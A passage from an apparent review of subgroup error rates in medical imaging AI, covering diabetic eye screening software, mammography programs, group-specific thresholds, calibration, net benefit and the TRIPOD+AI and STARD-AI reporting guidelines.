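Triage also makes missed disease the more serious error, because no human examines the images after a negative result. DRISTi's lower FPR in Black patients is therefore no advantage to them in triage, since it missed 16% of their referable disease, compared with 9% in White patients. Retmarker missed 20% in Black patients and 12% in White patients. Most of the missed patients had mild retinopathy with maculopathy, on which human graders often disagree.

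Retmarker and DRISTi also missed more advanced disease more often in Black patients than in White patients. Among patients with moderate-to-severe retinopathy but no maculopathy, Retmarker missed 33 of 161 visits by Black patients (20%) and 14 of 299 by White patients (5%). DRISTi missed 14% and 3%. The differences look much smaller in Rudnicka and colleagues' main figures, which combine these patients with those who also have maculopathy, whom the systems nearly always flag.

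Few of the missed patients were in immediate danger. Of 18,887 visits by patients with referable disease and reasonably good eyesight, each system missed between 5 and 24 that had led to an urgent referral for retinopathy. The claim of equity is therefore well supported for proliferative disease, but it overstates how equitable at least two systems are for less severe disease.

### A safety rule that widens the gap

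Rudnicka and colleagues also tested adding a simple rule to the software, under which a human would examine the images of anyone whose eyesight was 6/12 or worse. A person with 6/12 eyesight can read at six metres only what a person with normal sight can read at 12. The table shows the rule's effect on MONA.

| MONA | 30 to 44 | 75 and over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software alone** | | | |
| Referable disease found | 88.5% | 76.2% | 12 points |
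| Flagged without referable disease | 11.4% | 16.9% | 6 points |
| **Software plus eyesight rule** | | | |
| Referable disease found | 89.3% | 88.9% | Under 1 point |
| Flagged without referable disease | 16.0% | 46.6% | 31 points |

The rule almost eliminates the age gap in sensitivity, but it makes the gap in false positive rate five times as large. This is a good trade-off for triage, because the system misses less disease in older patients, although graders have more work. A hospital that chose a system only for its small gap in false positive rate would reject the safer option.

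### Human graders and older eyes

A system may do worse in one group because that group's images are harder to read. Comparing the system with human readers of the same images can test this. Rudnicka and colleagues did so for sensitivity, using the first human grader's verdicts.

Human graders also miss a larger share of disease in older patients. In 2014 to 2022 records from two London programmes, first graders correctly referred 99.4% of active proliferative retinopathy in patients under 30 (306 of 308 visits). The share fell steadily with age, to 91.7% at 75 and over (455 of 496). This decline supports the explanation that older eyes are harder to photograph and read.

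The comparison favours the graders in one respect, because second graders rarely check visits that the first grader called healthy. Most of the disease that first graders miss completely is therefore not counted, and their true sensitivity is lower than the published figure.

Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight systems did as well as or better than first graders at detecting moderate-to-severe and proliferative retinopathy, but their comparison favours the software in one respect. To get credit for a case, a grader had to call it referable, while a system had only to flag some retinopathy. In practice, a first grader who sees any retinopathy also passes the visit to a second grader, so it is fairer to count every visit where the first grader saw some. By that measure, graders found 98.4% of proliferative disease in 2021 and 2022. DRISTi, EyeArt and NEC found slightly more, but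 they also flag at least a quarter of healthy visits. The other five systems found less.

In patients aged 75 and over, the graders' figure was 97.8%. MONA, OphtAI and Remidio, which have the lowest false positive rates, found about 93%. The study doesn't make a similar comparison for false positives, so it doesn't show whether human graders also raise more false alarms in older patients.

### False alarms on negative mammograms

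American radiologists often use software to help read mammograms (breast X-rays). In *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm*, Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2024) tested one authorised program on tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that combines X-rays from several angles. They selected 4,855 women at Duke University whose screening examinations between 2016 and 2019 were negative and who had no breast cancer in the next two years. To include enough women from smaller groups, they chose a sample that was 27% White, 26% Black, 28% Asian and 19% Hispanic.

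The program was ProFound AI 3.0, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study of Mammography AI Software Notes 50 Percent Higher Likelihood*. It gives a "case score" for the level of certainty that cancer is present and a "risk score" for the chance of cancer within a year. The researchers used the vendor's threshold for each score. None of the women had cancer, so every positive call was a false positive.

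After adjustment for age and breast density, the odds of a false-positive case score were 1.5 times as high for Black women as for White women, and 0.7 times as high for Asian women. Compared with women aged 51 to 60, the odds were 0.6 times as high at ages 41 to 50 and 1.9 times as high at 71 to 80. All the confidence intervals exclude 1, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

An odds ratio of 1.5 means that the odds of a false positive are 50% higher for Black women than for White women. The relative increase in probability is smaller than the 50% given in the Diagnostic Imaging headline. If 10% of White women had a false positive, about 14% of Black women would have one. If the rate in White women were 40%, the rate in Black women would be 50%. The published summary gives no rates by group, so the number of additional false positives is unclear.

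*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) provides false-positive data by race for a narrower group, women who had a clip in the breast from an earlier biopsy. Among those without cancer, the software gave a high score to 6% of White women and 10% of other women. These rates are calculated from the study's counts without adjusting for age, and the women with false positives were older on average, as in Nguyen and colleagues' study.

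Nguyen and colleagues were surprised that age mattered, since the case score depends only on the images and radiologists can't easily tell a woman's age from a mammogram. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Age, Race Impact AI Performance on Digital Mammograms* (2024) describes a 59-year-old Black woman who received a case score of 96 because of calcium deposits in her blood vessels. These deposits become more common with age and may account for some of the false alarms in older women, but one image isn't enough to estimate how many.

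The results for the risk score are harder to interpret, because a program that predicts a 2% chance of cancer isn't wrong if the woman stays healthy. The odds of a "false-positive" risk score were 3.5 times as high at ages 61 to 70 as at 51 to 60, and 2.8 times as high in women with extremely dense breasts as in those with fatty breasts. Diagnostic Imaging mistakenly attributes the 3.5 to the case score. As with melanoma, some of the higher scores at older ages may reflect a higher risk. Checking this would require data on women who developed cancer, whom the study excluded.

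For the same reason, the study did not measure sensitivity. Besides raising more false alarms in Black women, the program might find a larger share of their cancers, as it would if it simply gave them higher scores, or it might find a smaller share. Nguyen and colleagues warn that radiologists who follow the program's advice could recall too many Black women for further tests. This is plausible, but the study measured the program's flags, not radiologists' decisions.

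### A threshold from the wrong age group

False positives also depend on which women the developers used to set the threshold. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (2025) measured this for three systems by setting thresholds on one age group and applying them to a screening population of all ages.

| Ages used to set the threshold | Change in FPR in the whole population |
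|---|---|
| 40 to 49 | 130% to 232% higher |
| 50 to 69 | 26% to 37% higher |

Setting the thresholds on women aged 40 to 49 more than doubled the false positive rate in all three systems, but raised cancer detection by only 19% to 36%. The systems were less accurate in younger women, so finding most of their cancers probably required a much lower threshold than older women needed. Setting the thresholds on women aged 70 to 74 reduced both false positives and cancer detection.

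### Software as the second reader

In British breast screening, two people read every mammogram. If they disagree, others decide whether to recall the woman, a step called arbitration. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested what would happen if Google's software replaced the second reader.

The researchers used past mammograms of 50,000 women from two London centres, 45,602 of whom were suitable for the software. Its developer had set a separate threshold for each centre, using the records of 10,000 other women from each. In the human arm, the researchers used the original two readers' decisions, and in the AI arm, they replaced the second reader's decision with the software's. Then 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases from the two arms. One centre arbitrates only disagreements, and the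 other every recall.

| Women without cancer | Human arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| At least one reader wanted a recall | 8.7% | 11.8% |
| Recalled after arbitration | 3.5% | 3.2% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had more false positives than the human arm, but afterwards it had slightly fewer. Arbitrators overruled the software in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases (74%) where it flagged a healthy woman for recall. Testing the software without arbitration would have greatly overstated how many healthy women would be recalled.

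Those corrections required more arbitrations, which rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements and by 22% at the other. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall, by 36% and 44% respectively, if an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

Arbitrators also overruled the software in 93 women who did have cancer. Most of these cancers were found only later, through symptoms or at the next screening three years on. Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 32% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, compared with 15% in the human arm. After arbitration, the figures were 9% and 6%. Arbitration protected healthy women from false alarms, but it also removed most of the software's advantage in early detection. A correct flag did not always mean that the software had located the cancer. In 36 of the 84 women whose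 cancer the researchers could locate, it had not marked the right place.

### Comparing software with people in each group

Warren and colleagues compared the two arms in 29 groups, defined by age, ethnicity, deprivation, breast density, type of X-ray machine and whether the woman had been screened before. They found no notable differences between the arms.

The study provides better evidence about false positives than about missed cancers. It included about 4,100 Black women, enough to estimate specificity to within about 0.6 percentage points. But it had only 723 cancers in total, and 25 of the 29 groups had fewer than 300. If cancer was as common in Black women as in the whole sample, they had about 65 cases. Comparing both arms on the same women helps, because only the women on whom the arms disagree affect the difference, but it can't fully compensate for so few cancers.

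Sensitivity was lower in the AI arm for two groups, one of which was women X-rayed on Siemens machines. The difference for these women was 5.7 percentage points, but that is only two of 35 cancers. It is still worth testing in a larger sample, because Siemens machines supplied only 0.9% of the software's training images but make up 16% of the machines in the national programme.

The study's noninferiority margin was also very wide for false positives, allowing specificity to be up to five percentage points lower in the AI arm than in the human arm. Since the human arm recalled 3.5% of healthy women, the software could have more than doubled that rate and stayed within the margin. The actual results were much better than this, and Warren and colleagues acknowledge that a narrower margin was possible. But a finding that the software was noninferior in a certain group would not, on its own,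 rule out a much higher recall rate among healthy women in that group.

A program's unequal results can look quite different when compared with those of human readers. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* (2024) compared a program with radiologists in women with different amounts of dense breast tissue, which can hide a tumour.

| | Program | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
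| Specificity, non-dense breasts | 96.1% | 86.5% |
| Specificity, heterogeneously dense breasts | 93.6% | 77.9% |

Both the program and the radiologists raised more false alarms in denser breasts, but the radiologists' specificity fell by almost nine percentage points and the program's by less than three. On false positives alone, women with dense breasts stood to benefit most from the program. But its sensitivity in this group was 64%, compared with 76% for the radiologists. These percentages fit 21 and 25 of 33 cancers, so the difference could be due to chance.

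Comparing software with people shows whether a group would be worse off than it is now, but not whether groups would be treated equally. Suppose radiologists falsely recall 3% of healthy women in one group and 6% in another, and software recalls 2% and 6%. Neither group is worse off, but the gap has grown from three percentage points to four. To show this, a study needs to report the error rates of both the radiologists and the software in every group.

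### From a flag to its consequences

The same gap between groups in a screening programme's false positive rate can have very different effects. If a programme flags 10% of 1,000 healthy people in group A and 20% of 1,000 healthy people in group B, 100 people in group A and 200 in group B receive false positives.

| What follows a positive call | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| A human reading that everybody has today | No extra tests | No extra tests |
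| Arbitration that overrules 74% of false positives | 26 recalls | 52 recalls |
| Direct referral to hospital | 100 appointments | 200 appointments |

The middle row assumes that arbitrators are equally good at correcting the program's mistakes in both groups. If they overruled 80% of false positives in group A but only 60% in group B, there would be 20 recalls in group A and 80 in group B. The recall rate would then be four times as high in group B, although the program's FPR is only twice as high. Arbitrators could also reduce the gap if the program's mistakes in group B were easy to recognise. To find out which happens, researchers need to count the healthy people in each group who are recalled or referred at the end of the process, as well as those the program flags at the start.

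## Separate thresholds, calibration and net benefit as responses

A hospital that finds unequal error rates can give each group its own threshold, ask the developer to retrain the model, or leave the gap as it is. Leaving it can be the best choice for patients when one group's higher scores match a higher risk, but error rates alone don't show whether they do.

### A threshold for each group

Hardt, Price and Srebro made the best-known case for separate thresholds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Their criterion, equalized odds, requires the same sensitivity and false positive rate (FPR) in every group. To meet it, they leave the trained model unchanged and let the threshold depend on the patient's group.

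In the invented example, every score in group B is 0.5 higher than in group A. The shared threshold of 0.355 gives a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 64% in group A, but 98% and 44% in group B. Raising group B's threshold by 0.5, to 0.855, cancels the shift and gives group B the same sensitivity and specificity as group A. Among 1,000 patients in group B, 100 of them ill, this reduces false positives from 502 to 325 but increases missed cases from two to five.

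Hardt and colleagues show that if groups share one ROC curve, a separate fixed threshold for each group can equalise sensitivity and false-positive rate at any point on the curve, even if a single threshold puts the groups at different points. Some chest X-ray results look consistent with a shared curve. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, Lotfinia and colleagues' models detected a median of 50% of findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients, with false-positive rates of 13% and 28%. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold low enough to detect 70% of findings in Hispanic patients would also flag about 27% of those without the finding, close to the 28% for White patients. This calculation is rough because it uses medians over 117 models, and Lotfinia and colleagues did not test separate thresholds within hospitals.

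Separate thresholds are unreliable for small groups. If a group has 35 diseased validation patients, the threshold for 95% sensitivity is the second-lowest of their 35 scores. The true sensitivity at that score could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%, so the new threshold may produce a difference between groups as large as the one it was meant to remove.

### When the ROC curves differ

In the invented example, groups A and C have the same AUROC but differently shaped ROC curves. The curves cross at 88% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Apart from calling everybody positive or everybody negative, this is the only point where fixed thresholds can give both groups the same error rates, and a clinic that wants 95% sensitivity can't use it.

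For such cases, Hardt and colleagues propose randomising. At 95% sensitivity, group C's specificity is 45%, and no threshold can improve on that. To match this in group A, the clinic could raise group A's threshold to 0.6 and then call a randomly chosen 38% of the patients below it positive. Group A's sensitivity would stay at 95%, but its specificity would fall from 64% to 45%. Group A would have about 170 more false alarms per 900 healthy patients, and nobody in group C would be better off.

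Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, cite this "levelling down" as a reason to reject strict equality in medicine. Hardt and colleagues defend it as an incentive, because a decision maker held to the performance of the worst-served group has a reason to collect better data on that group. This argument is more persuasive for a bank, which loses business when its scores are poor, than for a clinic, where group A's patients would have the extra biopsies until a better model was available.

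Hardt and colleagues also propose a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which in disease detection requires only equal sensitivity. Two fixed thresholds achieve this, 0.355 for group A and −0.13 for group C, and no patient's result is decided at random. Specificity would still differ, at 64% for group A and 45% for group C. Equal sensitivity seems the more sensible target for triage, where a missed disease is usually the worse error.

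### Knowing each patient's group

A clinic that uses a separate threshold for each group needs a group label for every new patient, whereas a study needs labels only for its test patients. Lotter's thresholds for each X-ray view don't require group labels, since the view is a property of the image.

Separate thresholds can harm patients whose group is recorded wrongly. If a clinic records a group A patient as group B, it will apply the threshold of 0.855, at which the classifier misses 13% of disease in group A instead of 5%. Skin type is especially prone to mislabeling because raters often disagree about it. Age is easier to record, but with an age-specific threshold, the same photograph could be called positive the day before a patient's 65th birthday and negative the day after.

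The law may also forbid separate thresholds. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores for different races or sexes in hiring. Other laws govern medicine, and it isn't obvious whether a court would treat a race-specific threshold as discrimination or as the correction of a faulty instrument.

Ignoring race can harm patients, though many people object in principle to treating two patients with the same score differently because of their race. *Designing equitable algorithms* considers a model that decides who should have diabetes screening. If the model leaves out race and ethnicity, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients would be screened when they could expect it to leave them worse off. This supports using race to estimate a patient's risk accurately,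 but not adjusting thresholds until the error rates match, which can mean treating people at the same risk differently.

### Skin-type thresholds for outlining psoriasis

Stothers and colleagues (2025), in *Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation*, tested separate thresholds on a different task. Their networks outline psoriasis in photographs, which helps doctors estimate how much of the skin is affected. The network gives every pixel a score, and the pixels above the threshold form the outline. The researchers measured its quality with the Dice score:

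Dice = 2 × (area in both outlines) / (area in the program's outline + area in the expert's outline)

They chose one threshold for all skin types and another for each type, then compared them on held-out images.

| Dice score | Shared threshold | Threshold for each skin type |
|---|---|---|
| **Type IV** | | |
| U-Net | 0.691 | 0.657 |
| ResU-Net | 0.723 | 0.730 |
| SETR-small | 0.597 | 0.575 |
| **Type V** | | |
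| U-Net | 0.557 | 0.563 |
| ResU-Net | 0.593 | 0.561 |
| SETR-small | 0.449 | 0.442 |
| **Type VI** | | |
| U-Net | 0.475 | 0.590 |
| ResU-Net | 0.556 | 0.656 |
| SETR-small | 0.535 | 0.594 |

All three networks improved on type VI, by 11% to 24%. An improvement is plausible because the best threshold for type VI was well below the shared one in every network, but its size is very uncertain. Only 16 of the dataset's 754 images were of type VI, so the researchers chose the threshold on about five images and tested it on about six. Several results for types IV and V got worse, which suggests that some thresholds were overfitted to the images used to choose them.

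Stothers and colleagues acknowledge that the method is harder to apply to yes-or-no diagnosis. The Dice score falls when an outline is too large or too small, so each skin type has a best threshold. A diagnostic classifier has no best threshold until someone decides how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer.

They also consider the cost of labelling skin type negligible because, they say, programs now do it with more than 95% accuracy. That figure is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's 46% agreement with a dermatologist. Human raters also disagree with one another, so it is unclear whose labels a program's accuracy should be measured against.

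### Retraining with a penalty for the worst group

Retraining aims to correct the model itself, so that a clinic can keep one threshold and need not know the patient's group. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding two penalties to the usual training objective.

Networks learn from small batches of images, here 64 at a time. In each batch, the training program finds the group whose ill patients have the lowest average predicted probability, since the model is likeliest to miss disease there. Age bands, races and sexes all compete on one list. The program then adds this penalty, unless it is negative:

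log Σ e^(score of each healthy patient) + log Σ e^(−score of each ill patient in the worst group)

The largest terms dominate each sum, so the penalty is high when the lowest-scoring ill patients in that group rank below the highest-scoring healthy patients in the batch. A mirror-image penalty applies to the group whose healthy patients have the highest average probability. Unlike a new threshold, these penalties can change the ranking of patients, so they could in principle help a group with a worse ROC curve.

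Kurian and colleagues measured the remaining disparity between groups as

1 − ½ × (lowest sensitivity / highest sensitivity + lowest FPR / highest FPR)

Zero means equal rates. Groups A and B in the invented example would have a disparity of 0.19 at the shared threshold.

| Average disparity by age, race and sex | Ordinary training | Five earlier methods | New penalties | Change in AUROC with new penalties |
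|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, 3,300 eye scans | 0.354 | 0.252 to 0.330 | 0.226 | −0.006 |
| Three chest X-ray findings, 82,282 images | 0.254 | 0.154 to 0.195 | 0.127 | −0.007 |

Halving the disparity in chest X-rays with so small a loss of AUROC is impressive, but ratios don't show whether results improved for the worst-served group or got worse for the best-served group. The threshold could also account for part of the change. The researchers chose it on validation data to maximise sensitivity plus specificity, so the ordinary and retrained models may have quite different operating points. The chest X-ray data included only patients with at least one of the three findings. The false positives for fluid around the lungs therefore came from patients with an enlarged heart or a partly collapsed lung, and the false-positive rate could differ in a hospital where many X-rays are normal.

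### Corrections that fail at the next hospital

Kurian and colleagues did not test their models at an outside hospital, where earlier fairness corrections often failed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on MIMIC-CXR, using ordinary training and five methods meant to make models fairer or more robust.

The corrections worked at the original hospital. When ordinary models were used to detect an enlarged heart, their rates of missed disease differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 and over. Some corrected models closed this gap with a similar AUROC.

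The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from other collections. Models with a higher AUROC at the first hospital generally had a higher one elsewhere too, but fairness was much less predictable. They examined 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a way of grouping patients. In five, the models that were fairer at the first hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in another three the relationship was positive but weak. But for fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation between fairness at the first hospital and elsewhere was 0.98, so some corrections carry over.

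A model with no gap at one site can also show one at another. A model trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays with no finding missed disease about equally often in women and men there. On the Boston X-rays, its rate of missed disease rose by 3.9 percentage points in women and 0.8 in men.

Yang and colleagues found that models whose internal features contained less information about age, race and sex were often fairer at new hospitals. The amount of this information may be a better guide for choosing a model than the model's fairness on the original data. But a hospital can't rely on either without testing the model on its own patients.

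Thresholds don't always transfer well either. In the diabetic eye disease study, sensitivity fell from 94% to 43%. But a threshold is much easier to correct, because a hospital with enough confirmed diagnoses can reset it without access to the network.

### Equal PPV or equal error rates

Some researchers think equal error rates are the wrong goal. Their argument starts from an identity that Chouldechova (2017) used in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a paper about scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend.

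Suppose a classifier assesses N patients, and a share p of them have the disease. It finds p × N × sensitivity of the ill patients and raises (1 − p) × N × FPR false alarms. The number of false alarms per correct call is also (1 − PPV) / PPV, so

((1 − p) × FPR) / (p × sensitivity) = (1 − PPV) / PPV

and therefore

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

Suppose a developer promises a sensitivity of 90% and a PPV of 30% in two groups, one with a prevalence of 5% and the other with a prevalence of 10%.

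| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 5% | Prevalence 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 45 of 50 | 90 of 100 |
| False positives, if PPV is 30% | 105 of 950 | 210 of 900 |
| FPR | 11% | 23% |

The second group has twice as many true positives, so at the same PPV it must also have twice as many false positives, spread over slightly fewer healthy people. The developer therefore can't equalize PPV, sensitivity and false positive rate across the two groups unless prevalence is equal or the classifier produces no false positives. More data or a better network can lower both false positive rates, but it can't make them equal while PPV and sensitivity are also equal.

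### One calibrated threshold, unequal errors

The same conflict arises when scores are calibrated. Suppose everyone has a risk of either 5% or 20%, the model assigns each person the correct risk, and the threshold is 10%. The groups differ only in the share of people whose risk is 20%.

| Per 1,000 people | Lower-risk group | Higher-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| People at 20% risk, all flagged | 200, of whom 40 ill | 500, of whom 100 ill |
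| People at 5% risk, none flagged | 800, of whom 40 ill | 500, of whom 25 ill |
| PPV | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 80% |
| FPR | 17% | 46% |

The model's probabilities are right for everyone, and it treats people at equal risk alike. The false positive rates still differ by 29 percentage points, because more healthy people in the higher-risk group have features that indicate higher risk. Closing the gap would mean not flagging some people at 20% risk or flagging some at 5%.

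In real data, risk varies continuously and even the PPVs need not match. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which a calibrated score with a threshold of 0.50 has an FPR of 26.7% in one group and 9.3% in the other, with PPVs of 73.1% and 68.5%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 equalises the FPRs and nearly equalises sensitivity, but the published rates imply that the group's PPV would fall to about 54%. A person at 35% risk would be flagged in the second group, while a person at 45% risk would not be flagged in the first. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives a method for making decisions that equalise PPV when a simple threshold does not, though for some sets of groups no useful solution exists.

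Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model will usually perform unequally when groups differ in their underlying risks. An exception is when the disease looks the same in both groups and only its prevalence differs. A model that doesn't use the patient's group will then have equal error rates, but its probabilities will be too low for the group with more disease. If the model uses the group to correct those probabilities, its error rates will differ between the groups.

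The shift in the invented example can be read as such a correction if prevalence is 10% in group A and 23% in group B, or as an error if it is 10% in both groups.

A false positive rate can also fall without sparing any patient a false alarm, as *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out. Suppose a clinic raises 100 false alarms among 500 healthy older patients, an FPR of 20%. If it then examines another 500 older people with obviously healthy skin and flags none of them, the FPR falls to 10%, although the same 100 patients still have unnecessary biopsies.

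### Net benefit decides between the two readings

Net benefit puts missed disease and false alarms on one scale. It requires a threshold probability t, the risk at which treating and not treating are equally good choices:

Net benefit = (true positives − t / (1 − t) × false positives) / number of patients

At t = 10%, the weight is 1/9, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive. With the ADNEX counts, the model's net benefit is (414 − 164/9) / 894 = 0.443. Operating extensively on all 894 women would give (434 − 460/9) / 894 = 0.428, so using the model is only slightly better. Van Calster and colleagues recommend that studies report net benefit together with AUROC and a calibration plot.

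In group A, a score of 0.355 means a 3.0% risk, so a clinic that considers this the right threshold accepts about 33 false alarms to find one more ill patient. The table applies the same ratio to group B.

| Per 1,000 patients in group B | Shared threshold, 0.355 | Own threshold, 0.855 |
|---|---|---|
| **Prevalence 10%, so the shift is an error** | | |
| Missed | 2 | 5 |
| False positives | 502 | 325 |
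| Net benefit, in true positives | 83 | 85 |
| **Prevalence 23%, so the shift matches the risk** | | |
| Missed | 4 | 12 |
| False positives | 429 | 278 |
| Net benefit, in true positives | 213 | 210 |

The sensitivity and FPR at each threshold are the same in both halves of the table, but the separate threshold helps group B in the first half and harms it in the second. Recalibrating the scores leads to the same conclusion. At 10% prevalence, a score of 0.855 in group B corresponds to a risk of 3.0%, so a single probability threshold corresponds to a different score threshold in each group. Hardt and colleagues' remedy then agrees with calibration, and the two conflict only when the groups' risks really differ.

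In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) reason that a single threshold gives each group its highest net benefit if the model is calibrated in every group and each kind of error does the same harm in every group. They tested what fairness training adds to models that predict heart attacks and strokes over ten years from American insurance records. Doctors use such predictions to decide who should take statins, with thresholds of 7.5% and 20%.

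No fairness method gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training once the researchers had adjusted the thresholds for miscalibration. A penalty for unequal error rates brought the rates together, but as the penalty increased, AUROC fell in every group, and the strongest penalties pushed everybody's predicted risk towards the average. Yang and colleagues saw a related conflict in chest X-rays. For the "no finding" label, the models with the smallest gaps between groups in missed disease had the largest gaps in calibration.

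Recalibrating each group separately is not always worth the effort. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested this on vendor-controlled early warning systems and found that it produced almost the same decisions as a single calibration for everyone, at least in groups with plenty of data.

The statin study assumed that the recorded outcomes were equally accurate in every group and that there was enough treatment for everyone above the threshold. Neither assumption is safe in general. If doctors overlook disease in one group, as critics suspected had happened with the chest X-ray labels, a model can be calibrated to the records and still underestimate that group's risk.

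### Net benefit by group

Ordinary net benefit is awkward for comparing groups. If nobody receives treatment, it is zero in every group, although the group with more disease suffers more. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues therefore add a term for the disease that a group starts with:

Subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + λ × net benefit

Here p is the prevalence in the group and λ is the effectiveness of the treatment, from 0 (useless) to 1 (a complete cure). A value of 1 means the disease burdens nobody.

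They tested the measure on 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large health study. Their model predicts type 2 diabetes within five years, and people with a risk of 15% or more would join a lifestyle programme that prevents 58% of cases.

| Subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 9,380 | 9,572 | 9,801 |
| Programme guided by the model | 9,435 | 9,597 | 9,808 |

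Asian participants had the most diabetes and gained the most, so the gap between them and White participants narrowed from 421 to 373. A version of the model without ethnicity underestimated Asian participants' risk, and their net benefit was 32 lower. Enrolling a random 5% of people would also have narrowed the gap, by 25, but it would have made both groups worse off than having no programme. A gap between groups is therefore a poor measure of success on its own, even when it is a gap in net benefit.

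The framework can also support separate thresholds when treatment is scarce, because they can help a disadvantaged group with little loss of total net benefit. In a second example, the researchers chose people for lung cancer scans when there were only enough scans for 3% of the population. Giving the most deprived fifth a lower threshold could raise that group's net benefit by up to 4.2 per 10,000, while net benefit for the whole population fell by at most 0.8.

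Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues (2025) recommend routinely reporting subgroup net benefit for new models. A weakness of net benefit is that it depends on t and λ, which are partly value judgements. It is also harder to apply to imaging, where a positive call often leads to another test and the benefit of finding the disease early may be unknown.

### Errors at the threshold still have to be visible

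The strong case against equalising error rates does not extend to reporting them. As Wang and colleagues note, clinics typically apply the same decision rule to every group, and patients experience its errors however good the underlying probabilities are.

A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless. Suppose a program ignores the images of group B and gives every patient in the group a probability of 10%, which is the group's prevalence. The program is perfectly calibrated for that group, but with a threshold of 3% it flags every healthy person in it, so its FPR would be 100%. Many image classifiers don't produce probabilities, and ADAE's scores are closer to ranks, so the calibration argument applies to them only after someone converts their scores to probabilities.

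Two classifiers can have the same net benefit but divide the harm differently between missed cases and false alarms. At t = 10%, a classifier that finds 80 of 100 ill patients with 90 false alarms has the same net benefit as one that finds 75 with 45. Patients who dread a biopsy would choose differently from patients who dread a late diagnosis, but they can do so only if they see both the number of cases found and the number of false alarms.

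Pfohl and colleagues (2025) likewise recommend that researchers keep reporting results by group and add comparisons that control for a likely cause. For example, to compare older patients with everyone, they would weight the whole population to have the same mix of lesion types as the older group. If the difference in FPR disappeared, lesion type would explain it. But a bad model can pass this test if, for each lesion type, it performs equally badly in every group.

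Doctors also need the error rates to interpret a result. The odds of disease after a positive call are the odds beforehand multiplied by sensitivity / FPR. On PROVE-AI at the fitted threshold, that ratio for ADAE was 2.0 in patients under 65 and 1.3 in those aged 65 and over, so a positive call raised the odds of melanoma less in older patients. Neither AUROC nor PPV would have shown this. ADAE's PPV was higher in the older group, mostly because melanoma was already more likely there.

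## What reporting guidelines ask of studies, and what studies report

Readers can compare a classifier's errors between groups only if researchers report them for each group. Many medical journals expect researchers to follow reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a paper should contain. Two apply to diagnostic classifiers. TRIPOD+AI covers studies that develop or evaluate a model for predicting a diagnosis or a future outcome, and STARD-AI covers studies of how accurately an AI test detects a disease. A study could follow both in full without giving sensitivity and specificity by group.

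### TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI, item by item

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 main items and replaces a 2015 version written mainly for regression models. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* has 40 items and appeared in *Nature Medicine* in September 2025, according to its EQUATOR Network entry. The table compares the items that are relevant to errors by group.

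| | TRIPOD+AI | STARD-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Item 15: how researchers identified it, in development studies only | Item 15c: definition, rationale and whether it was prespecified |
| Results by group | Item 23a: performance with confidence intervals, "including for any key subgroups" | Item 21: any analyses of variability in accuracy. Item 23: bias and fairness assessments "if undertaken" |
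| Two-by-two table | No item | Item 30: test results against the reference standard |
| Demographic data | Item 20b: patients' characteristics, and differences across key demographic groups | Item 25: characteristics of the training, validation and test sets |
| Quality of the diagnoses | Item 8a: whether the method was consistent across sociodemographic groups | Items 16a to 16c: the reference standard, without mention of groups |
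| Mix of disease | No separate item | Items 26a and 26b: severity in patients with the disease, other diagnoses in those without |
| Fairness | Items 14 and 25: methods used to address it, and its place in the interpretation | Item 35: issues of fairness in the discussion |

Item 23a of TRIPOD+AI comes closest to requiring results by group. But the word "any" in the item lets researchers choose the groups, and Collins and colleagues do not prescribe a measure. A study that reported AUROC for women and for men, with confidence intervals, would satisfy the item.

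STARD-AI is weaker on groups, because researchers who made no fairness assessment have nothing to report under item 23. Researchers who tested a classifier of acoustic signals left that item blank in their copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, as its wording allows. (They also left the item on sample size blank, which is harder to excuse.)

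STARD-AI is stricter than TRIPOD+AI about thresholds, however. Its item 15c requires every study to explain how the threshold was set, while TRIPOD+AI's item 15 does not apply to studies that only evaluate existing models. Dominique and colleagues' comparison of the melanoma competition winners was largely a study of that kind, and it did not explain how its "95% threshold" was set, which STARD-AI would have required.

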